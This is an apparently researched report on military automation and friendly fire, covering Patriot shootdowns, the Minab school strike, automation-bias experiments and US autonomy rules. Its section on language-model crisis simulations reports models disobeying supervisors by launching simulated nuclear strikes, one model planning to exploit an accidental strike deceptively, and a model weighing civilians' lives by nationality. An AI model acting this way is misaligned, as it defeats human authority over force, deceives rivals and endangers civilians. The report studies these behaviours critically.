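Hawley's account suggests a common fault. He attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and concludes that there was no object behind it. The battery fired a PAC-3, a type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. The missile searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit the F/A-18, which happened to be there.

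He also disagrees with Central Command about the order. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself.

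The two versions may differ less than they seem to, since Hawley himself calls the instruction "tantamount to an order to engage", and an official summary might record it as one. His version also explains how trained operators confused an aircraft with something much faster, which the summary does not. If he is right, nobody meant to fire at that moment, and the precaution that commanders had added after the first accident helped cause the second.

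Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command told the Post that it had decided not to discipline anyone.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq fired no more of them. The Army later added more supervision of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training substantially. Hawley writes that crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned.

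### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot crews engaged. When friendly flights outnumber missiles this heavily, a system can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still kill friendly aircrew with a worrying share of its shots.

Let f be the chance that a Patriot crew fires on any one friendly flight by mistake. If crews also engage all nine real missiles, the share of their engagements that are aimed at friends is

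41,000f / (41,000f + 9)

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights make f about 1 in 20,500. The share is then 2 in 11, or 18%. For the share to fall below 1%, crews could make no more than one mistake in about 450,000 flights. Counting flights is a simplification, because some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The Board thought the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

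Friendly aircraft would make up a much smaller share of engagements if the enemy fired many more missiles. Suppose an enemy launched 600 missiles and drones a day, the lower figure that planners of the Dynamic Front exercise assumed, while allies flew as often as they did over Iraq and made mistakes at the same rate. Only about one engagement in 9,000 would be against a friendly aircraft. Crews would still shoot down two friendly aircraft a month, but they would also stop thousands of attacks. Automatic mode may therefore be sensible in a heavy bombardment and reckless on a quiet night. Using it well depends on whether commanders can tell which situation they are in and switch modes in time.

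The Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions, with new displays, software and training to support it. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and a proper repair of Mode 4, which had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many earlier exercises. The Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft couldn't reliably share and match their tracks, although people tended to assume they could. In a third incident during the war, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it belonged to the enemy.

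### Friendly fire since 2003

Twenty-one years later, a German crew nearly shot down an American drone. The frigate Hessen was in the Red Sea with an EU mission protecting merchant ships from Houthi attacks when, one evening in late February 2024, its crew detected a drone they couldn't identify. TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* cites a German defence ministry spokesman as saying that the crew tried to clarify with US forces what the drone was, failed, and fired two missiles. The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper with its IFF transponder switched off. Der Spiegel reported that technical faults in both missiles saved it, and that it was on a separate counter-terrorism mission.

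Both the Patriot crew and the Germans took an unanswered challenge as a sign of danger, but only the Germans knew they were missing information and tried to get it. They had a channel to the Americans but got no answer through it before they fired. The German naval journal marineforum described the drone as obviously not part of the allied plan. Neither account mentions automatic firing. It is not clear that more human control would have helped, but a shared list of who was flying in the area might have.

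Forces from the same country can fire on each other even when they share a network. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American Super Hornets within about a minute, destroying one and narrowly missing another. The crew had also targeted a third. Marine Corps Times (2025) reported that the Navy's inquiry attributed the shootdown to miscommunication, rushed training and failing equipment, and found it entirely avoidable. The ship and aircraft belonged to the same carrier group, so differences between national systems can't explain the mistake.

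Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, the largest recent loss between partners. In its statement, Central Command said who fired but not why. An inquiry comparable to the British one would need to establish whether the F-15Es' transponders were responding, what Kuwaiti controllers could see of American flights, and whether the identification came from a pilot or a ground battery. Without those answers, the case doesn't support any conclusion about automation.

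### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the strike happened at about 10.45 a.m. and killed at least 175 people. Later counts by outside bodies are lower. Amnesty International reports 156 dead, including more than 120 children.

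There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. ProPublica reported that Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Amnesty found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in an adjacent Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. The US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

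A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was itself the target, rejecting the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The planners could still have aimed at the building because they believed it was part of the naval base. If so, the strike was accidental employment, though that doesn't settle whether it was lawful.

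Most of what is known about how the school came to be on the target list comes from officials who spoke to reporters. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline overstates the findings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review described several failures, most of which had little to do with AI.

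American databases had listed the whole compound as military for years. By 2017, the school seems to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's move to a newer database had also been delayed. The Pentagon had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the site.

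To keep up the pace of the first day's strikes, staff used Palantir's Maven AI system to do in minutes work that had once taken hours. Some of them reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the intelligence on Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

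In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people for the strike in Minab. Analysts can compare old and new satellite images to find changes at a site, but it was unclear whether anyone had requested this for Minab. Without such a comparison, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

These accounts mostly agree about the facts but differ over what it means to blame AI. Even if Maven worked exactly as Palantir designed it, staff may have skipped checks because they thought the software was doing them. That would be a failure in how the military used AI. The failure would be more direct if the software itself proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. David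 Petraeus, the retired general named in the headline, was giving his opinion, not describing the inquiry's findings.

The Pentagon could probably settle much of this from its own records, which might show who or what nominated the school, whether Maven displayed the age of the intelligence, and how long anyone looked at it. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

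Allies have a direct interest in what caused the strike, because NATO has its own version of Maven. If the causes were old records and mistaken expectations, a multinational system would be vulnerable to the same errors, and it would have more databases to keep up to date and more people who might assume that someone else has checked.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

Only one of these cases involved a system known to use machine learning, software that finds patterns in examples instead of following criteria written by engineers. Central Command's chief technology officer said in 2024 that the system, Maven, used computer vision to find possible threats, in strikes that Airwars describes as the first the US military publicly linked to such algorithms. Maven has also done more ordinary work, such as suggesting which unit should strike each target in Iran, according to remarks by the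 Pentagon's AI chief reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

| Case | Software | Type | Who or what decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | Fixed rules | The battery crew |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot | Fixed rules | The command centre (Central Command), or the system after a misunderstood order (Hawley) |
| Reaper drone, 2024 | The Hessen's combat system | No machine learning reported | The ship's crew |
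| Minab school, 2026 | Maven | Includes machine learning, but its role in choosing the school is unresolved | Probably a person, but the inquiry is unpublished |

In automatic mode, Patriot is an autonomous weapon system even though it does not use machine learning. Maven is not an autonomous weapon system, though it can help choose a thousand targets. The Patriot cases are therefore good evidence about how crews supervise a fast machine, but poor evidence about errors specific to machine learning, such as a program misreading a type of image that was not in its training data. Investigators could read Patriot's criteria and see why a descending Tornado met them, but they might find no such rules to read in a learned classifier.

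### Recurring causes

The cases differ in technology and in scale, but several causes come up more than once.

- Someone on the same side had information that never reached the people firing. American forces knew about the Reaper, and an American analyst had noticed the school.
- Crews or software treated silence as a sign of an enemy. A broken transponder and one that somebody has switched off look the same as a hostile missile that has none.
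- People took repeated reports for independent ones. The Patriot posts reinforced each other's error in the F/A-18 case, and reviewers at Minab may have relied on the same old record.
- Software carried assumptions from another setting. Patriot had criteria for missiles from all over the world and a firing logic from a system built for nuclear war.
- People had been trained or pressed to move fast and trust the system. Psychologists have studied this tendency, automation bias, in controlled experiments.
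- Operators misunderstood what the machine would do or had already done. An officer didn't realise that "ready" meant "fire", and some targeting staff thought Maven was checking the age of its data.
- Somebody had already noticed the weakness. Exercises had exposed Mode 4's failings long before the war, and Hawley had written his warning 11 years before the Tornado's loss.

Failed communication is the most consistent factor, but better links would not prevent every accident. The Tornado's crew died partly because a Patriot battery was cut off from communications. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command centre were in touch, and their links spread a false alarm. The command centre had no other source of information that could show the Patriots were wrong.

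Fixes can also cause new problems, as the standby order did. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents" in Charles Perrow's sense. Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. An automatic comparison with public maps might well have identified the school, but it might also lead the next reviewer to assume there is no need to look.

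### Why there is no accident rate

Investigators start with an accident and work backwards, so they rarely examine crews who had the same software and training but held their fire. They can therefore show that trust in the system contributed to a death, but not how often that trust causes harm or saves lives. The Patriot figures are unusual in allowing even a rough estimate, but two shootdowns are too few for a precise one, since one more would have raised the rate by half.

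There is also no good comparison with forces that rely less on automation. Friendly fire happens without automation too. In the same weeks of 2003, a British tank crew fired on another British tank outside Basra and killed two soldiers, and an American attack aircraft killed a British soldier in an armoured vehicle. To judge whether Patriot's automation made friendly fire more likely, allies would need to know how many aircraft a slower, manual system would have shot down, and how many missiles it would have let through.

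Near misses would supply many more cases, but few become public. Hawley heard stories of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 war, none documented well enough to count. The Hessen's mistake is public because it involved two missile launches and the German ministry discussed it. If the crew had reached the Americans in time and held fire, outsiders would probably never have heard of it. Allies could learn from near misses by sharing incident reports, if each were willing to disclose its own mistakes.

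Secrecy limits what allies can learn even from well-known accidents. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary on the F/A-18, and a crucial detail, the order to the launchers, became public in a psychologist's memoir 14 years after the event. One ally's inquiry can also delay another's. The House of Commons' *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that Britain delayed its inquiry into the attack on the armoured vehicle until the American report was available. By contrast, the RAF Board credited the accuracy of its account of the Tornado's loss to the US Army's openness.

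## Experiments: how people and language models decide in a crisis

Researchers can't rerun the night of the Tornado's loss with a more sceptical Patriot crew, but in an experiment they can randomly assign people to get the same advice from either a machine or a person, and count the mistakes. They can also put language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries and see whether they start a war.

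### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. The countries were the United States, six that are now its allies, Russia and China. Participants learned which features to look for and practised on five aircraft. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, all partly hidden.

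After most answers, a "team member" recommended an identification, and participants could then change their answers. The researchers told some participants that the team member was an AI algorithm and others that it was a human analyst. They described the team member as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right. Participants switched their answers 23% of the time.

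Participants' knowledge of AI made some difference. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. After advice from the AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% at the lowest scores, rose to 25% towards the middle, and fell to 16% at the highest. They conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias, and compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

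The curve is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because it counts good and bad switches together, and switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The differences are also small, and the main statistical model accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who switched. A less prominent result is more useful. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches by those who knew least about AI were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most.

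Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Participants were also more likely to follow an adviser that had been extensively tested, but testing hardly affected those who distrusted AI in general. Sharing test records with an ally may therefore do little to persuade its most doubtful crews.

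### Cadets and officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, members of the public switched to its answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. These switches to a wrong answer occurred in 9.0% and 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

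The cadets also responded more sensibly to information about testing. They switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for an untested one, while the young civilians switched almost equally often for both.

Military training may not explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They volunteered for a little course credit, and they were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. The cadets' result is also based on only 20 bad switches.

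A bigger worry is that the AI in this experiment was wrong about half the time. A crew that has worked for months with a system that is nearly always right may stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people more often trust AI too little than too much. The 45% figure is probably inflated. It is meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). If those are the trials they counted, a cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it was recorded as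 rejecting the AI's advice. The finding about wrong advice would still hold.

Rejecting good advice can kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

In an experiment by researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers saw no sign of automation bias, though they caution that this is a single study.

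The few experiments closest to military practice suggest less automation bias than the accident investigations do. One explanation is that the Patriot crews trusted their system partly because the Army had taught them to. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell soldiers to trust software more than it deserves, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's psychology. An experiment on individuals who are free to ignore the software's advice will miss the effect of such procedures.

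The most direct lesson for allies is that joint training should teach crews to do the task without the machine, show them how it performed in tests, and have them practise with recommendations that instructors have deliberately made wrong. The errors should be rare and unannounced, because a crew that expects half of the advice to be bad will check all of it.

None of these experiments offered a second independent source, so the case for requiring one is more indirect. The Carnegie result suggests that officers judge a machine's recommendation differently when they can see the details behind it. But the F/A-18 shootdown showed that several reports can repeat the same error, so an ally's confirmation helps only if it comes from a different sensor or record.

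### Language models with nuclear weapons

The first well-known crisis simulations with language models used systems that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented countries. All five escalated at first, and some built up arms against each other. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons with little warning.

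*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move game about a US-China crisis. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to state the team's decision. The models also couldn't reproduce the effect of players' different backgrounds, so a simulated team of generals might behave too much like a simulated team of diplomats.

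Later models with better reasoning still had this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. An authority threshold offers little protection if the software can act without the required approval.

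Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. In three of the games, a model played against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side could see the other's choice until both had moved. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

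In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Opponents backed down in response to nuclear threats and strikes only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that tested it only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

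Payne also built accidents into the game. The computer occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. This happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 launched two all-out nuclear strikes, both because the computer had replaced a less extreme choice. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

Some models treated their own accidents as an advantage. After one accident, Gemini wrote that it had "likely convinced Beta that I am more risk-prone than I actually am" and planned to exploit that impression. A government that has just fired by accident will usually want its rival to know quickly that it was an accident, but a model asked for advice may recommend keeping quiet.

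### Is it the model or the game?

Payne's scenarios encouraged aggression. Some included a warning to a player that the opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for being unpredictable. The study had no human players for comparison. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

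League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result in a game about two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to the use of nuclear weapons.

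League and Dawson suspect that the objective given to the models caused the escalation. Other analysts blame the models' training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. A few runs of each version aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially since League and Dawson also let the models write their own moves, while Payne had them choose from a menu. The cause affects the remedy, because an ally can rewrite an instruction more easily than it can retrain a model. But League and Dawson's explanation is only mildly reassuring, since military staff normally give planning software an objective.

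*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest test so far. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models across 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

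That looks very different from nuclear use in 95% of games, partly because each game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, slightly more than in any of the eight models, nuclear use would occur in a little under half of the games. Payne's more heated scenarios may explain some of the remaining gap.

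Jensen and colleagues asked the models every question five times, with the options in random order. The five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option on one attempt and a non-nuclear option on another. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

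Language can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game, against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version the country was already sure to win, so a strike could only remove any remaining doubt. The table shows the share of 30 attempts in which three of the models still recommended a strike.

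| Model | English | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Touchent then wrote to Claude Sonnet in English but told it to reason in Japanese. It launched 37% of the time, compared with 93% when told to reason in English and 40% when given no instruction about which language to reason in. These results are weak evidence about real nuclear policy, because the prompt demanded a win, described the exercise as an academic game and never mentioned civilians. But they suggest that a French and a British officer could ask the same model the same question, each in their own language, and get opposite recommendations.

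All of these models are old as of December 2026. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic to Claude Fable 5.2, and Google to Gemini 4. The newer models are much more capable, but not necessarily more restrained.

The only available test of a late-2026 model is a blogger's informal experiment with few runs. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 attempts when those civilians were American, but it struck 13 times when they were French and 27 times when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A coalition would want to repeat the experiment properly before several countries relied on one model to weigh harm to civilians.

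### What to let AI advise on

These crisis simulations provide little evidence on whether AI is more warlike than people, because only Lamparth and colleagues' put human experts in the same situation. The models agreed with those experts about half the time. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers. The stronger reason to limit the use of these models is that their advice is unstable. A commander shouldn't base a decision to threaten or use force on a recommendation that might change if somebody asked again, mentioned a deadline or switched to French.

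Allies could let models summarise reports and list possible actions but not recommend a level of force. If they do allow recommendations, staff should ask the model several times, vary the wording and show the commander any differences between the answers. Consistent answers may still reflect poor judgement, so asking one model repeatedly does not replace consulting a second source. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

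Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons leave this gap open, because a leader can make the final decision after reading only the options a model proposed. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could magnify people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Rules on AI advice should therefore also limit how much of it reaches leaders.

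One argument against a complete ban is that League and Dawson's models found peaceful ways out of two crises, and a tired staff might overlook such options. A model used only to suggest ways to de-escalate would carry less risk, and allies could test it against human teams before relying on it.

### Do games tell us about commanders?

Members of the public face no real consequences if they misidentify an aircraft in an online survey, and no one dies when a wargame player attacks a city. Horowitz and Kahn defended their sample by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. Their later work with Samotin weakens that defence, because cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. The survey is therefore a poor basis for predicting how many mistakes a real air defence crew will make.

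These experiments are better at comparing conditions than at predicting rates. Researchers randomly chose which participants were told that the adviser was well tested, so the resulting difference in behaviour can be attributed to that information. The effect appeared in the full public sample and was larger among the cadets, so it is a reasonable guide for training officers. Researchers can also make the task more realistic, as in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a close replica of a military targeting system. Even a perfect replica would leave out the fear of being killed, so accident investigations are still needed to check the results.

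This objection applies differently to language models, because the model in an experiment may be the same one that a headquarters uses, whereas a student only stands in for a general. However, the headquarters will have added its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing that complete system separately. The game itself can also mislead, because wargames push players towards action while real governments often wait, as League and Dawson note.

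### Trust between allies

No published experiments seem to test whether AI-enabled weapons make allies trust each other less, or make their citizens less willing to support joint operations. The closest research covers people's views of their own country's weapons, or of autonomous weapons in general.

Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann surveyed people in the United States, Germany, Brazil and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for using these weapons in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If Germans and Americans respond alike to that risk, one bad accident could reduce support for a joint operation in both countries. But the researchers did not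 ask about an accident caused by an ally.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on how a weapon's autonomy affects Americans' support for using force, their trust in the system and how much they blame the drone operator when civilians die. They, too, studied the public of a single country.

Opinion polls suggest that other countries' choices affect public support for AI weapons. In 2025 a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other nations had developed them first. Gallup asked about other nations in general, and people may react differently to an ally's weapons than to a rival's.

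*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) places eight language models in six roles in a simulated dispute between allies over Greenland, and compares the models' actions with those of real governments in territorial disputes since 1945. Such a simulation can suggest how a crisis inside NATO might unfold, but it can't measure whether a Danish officer would trust an American targeting system afterwards.

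Researchers could study that question by changing the aircraft task slightly. They would give officers from several allied countries the same recommendation and randomly attribute it to their own country's AI, a partner's AI or a partner's human analyst. Some officers would also see the partner's test results. If officers rejected good advice from a partner's AI more often than from their own, and seeing the test results eliminated that difference, allies would have a strong practical reason to share them.

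## Written rules: when allied forces may let a machine engage

Officers on operations work under written rules about who may order force and on what conditions, whereas the people in these experiments were free to accept or reject a machine's advice. Allied governments agree that people remain responsible for what their weapons do, but they haven't agreed on whether a person must approve each shot. In most of their texts, they avoid the question by calling for an "appropriate" level of human involvement.

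### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense published its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Its central rule is that designers must build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch complained that the revision did not clarify this phrase.

The vagueness is deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement doesn't require manual control. A commander who decides how, when, where and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits.

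Other clauses are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its builders must test it against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and test it again after they change the software. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. By Hawley's account, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 misunderstood this division.

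The directive allows for some accidents. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

An autonomous weapon normally also needs the approval of three senior officials, once before full development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them before development, and the head of acquisition before fielding. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Some weapons skip this review, though not the testing:

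- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.

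A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode would probably qualify as an operator-supervised defence. Exempting such defences from review makes sense because incoming missiles leave little time to respond, but it means the three officials may never examine the kind of weapon involved in the best-documented shootdowns of allied aircraft. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

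A weapon that attacks only a "specific target group" is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, so the definition of that term matters. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the directive doesn't settle whether the drones may now hunt for tanks one by one. Under the 2023 glossary, a general class of targets, or even one model of tank, is not a specific target group, so a weapon that a crew releases against "any tank of this type" is autonomous. The article nonetheless treats very broad targets, such as any armoured vehicle, as an open question.

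### What the 2023 revision changed

Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office and co-wrote the aircraft identification study, told reporters the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). That is true of the central rule, but some smaller edits matter to allies.

The 2023 revision added the limit on area; the US Department of Defense had mentioned only time in 2012. The revision also removed a clause requiring designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that a weapon that lost its communications link could not pick new targets by itself. A drone deliberately built to pick new targets after losing its link counts as autonomous under both versions and needs the senior review. But the 2023 test is whether a weapon is *intended* to work autonomously, and the text no longer specifically requires designers to guard against one that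 starts choosing targets when an enemy jams it.

In 2012 the deputy secretary could waive every part of the review except the legal one. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, but another paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon.

The directive binds only the Pentagon, so an ally that buys an American autonomous weapon will apply its own threshold for letting it engage. American officials approve exports of these weapons through the ordinary procedures for protecting technology, and Human Rights Watch pointed out that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country.

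### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to a Just Security article published that day. By early December, no new text seems to have been made public or announced.

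The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it. By law it must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but it doesn't have to tell the public or allies. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex. So the 2023 directive is the latest public version, and outsiders can't yet tell whether an update exists or what it changed.

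The memorandum gives few details about what the update should contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and for a yearly review of the directive, but it doesn't mention human judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision schedule. Yearly reviews may help the rules keep up with the technology, but an ally that writes its own rules to match the American ones could find them out of date a year later.

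US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. According to his office, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had considered that adversaries might cause or exploit an accident with an autonomous weapon to undermine American basing and overflight rights. A host government whose citizens die in such an accident may come under heavy pressure to close a base, and an enemy who can spoof the weapon could create that pressure with little effort.

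The pressure for speed has grown since then. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced

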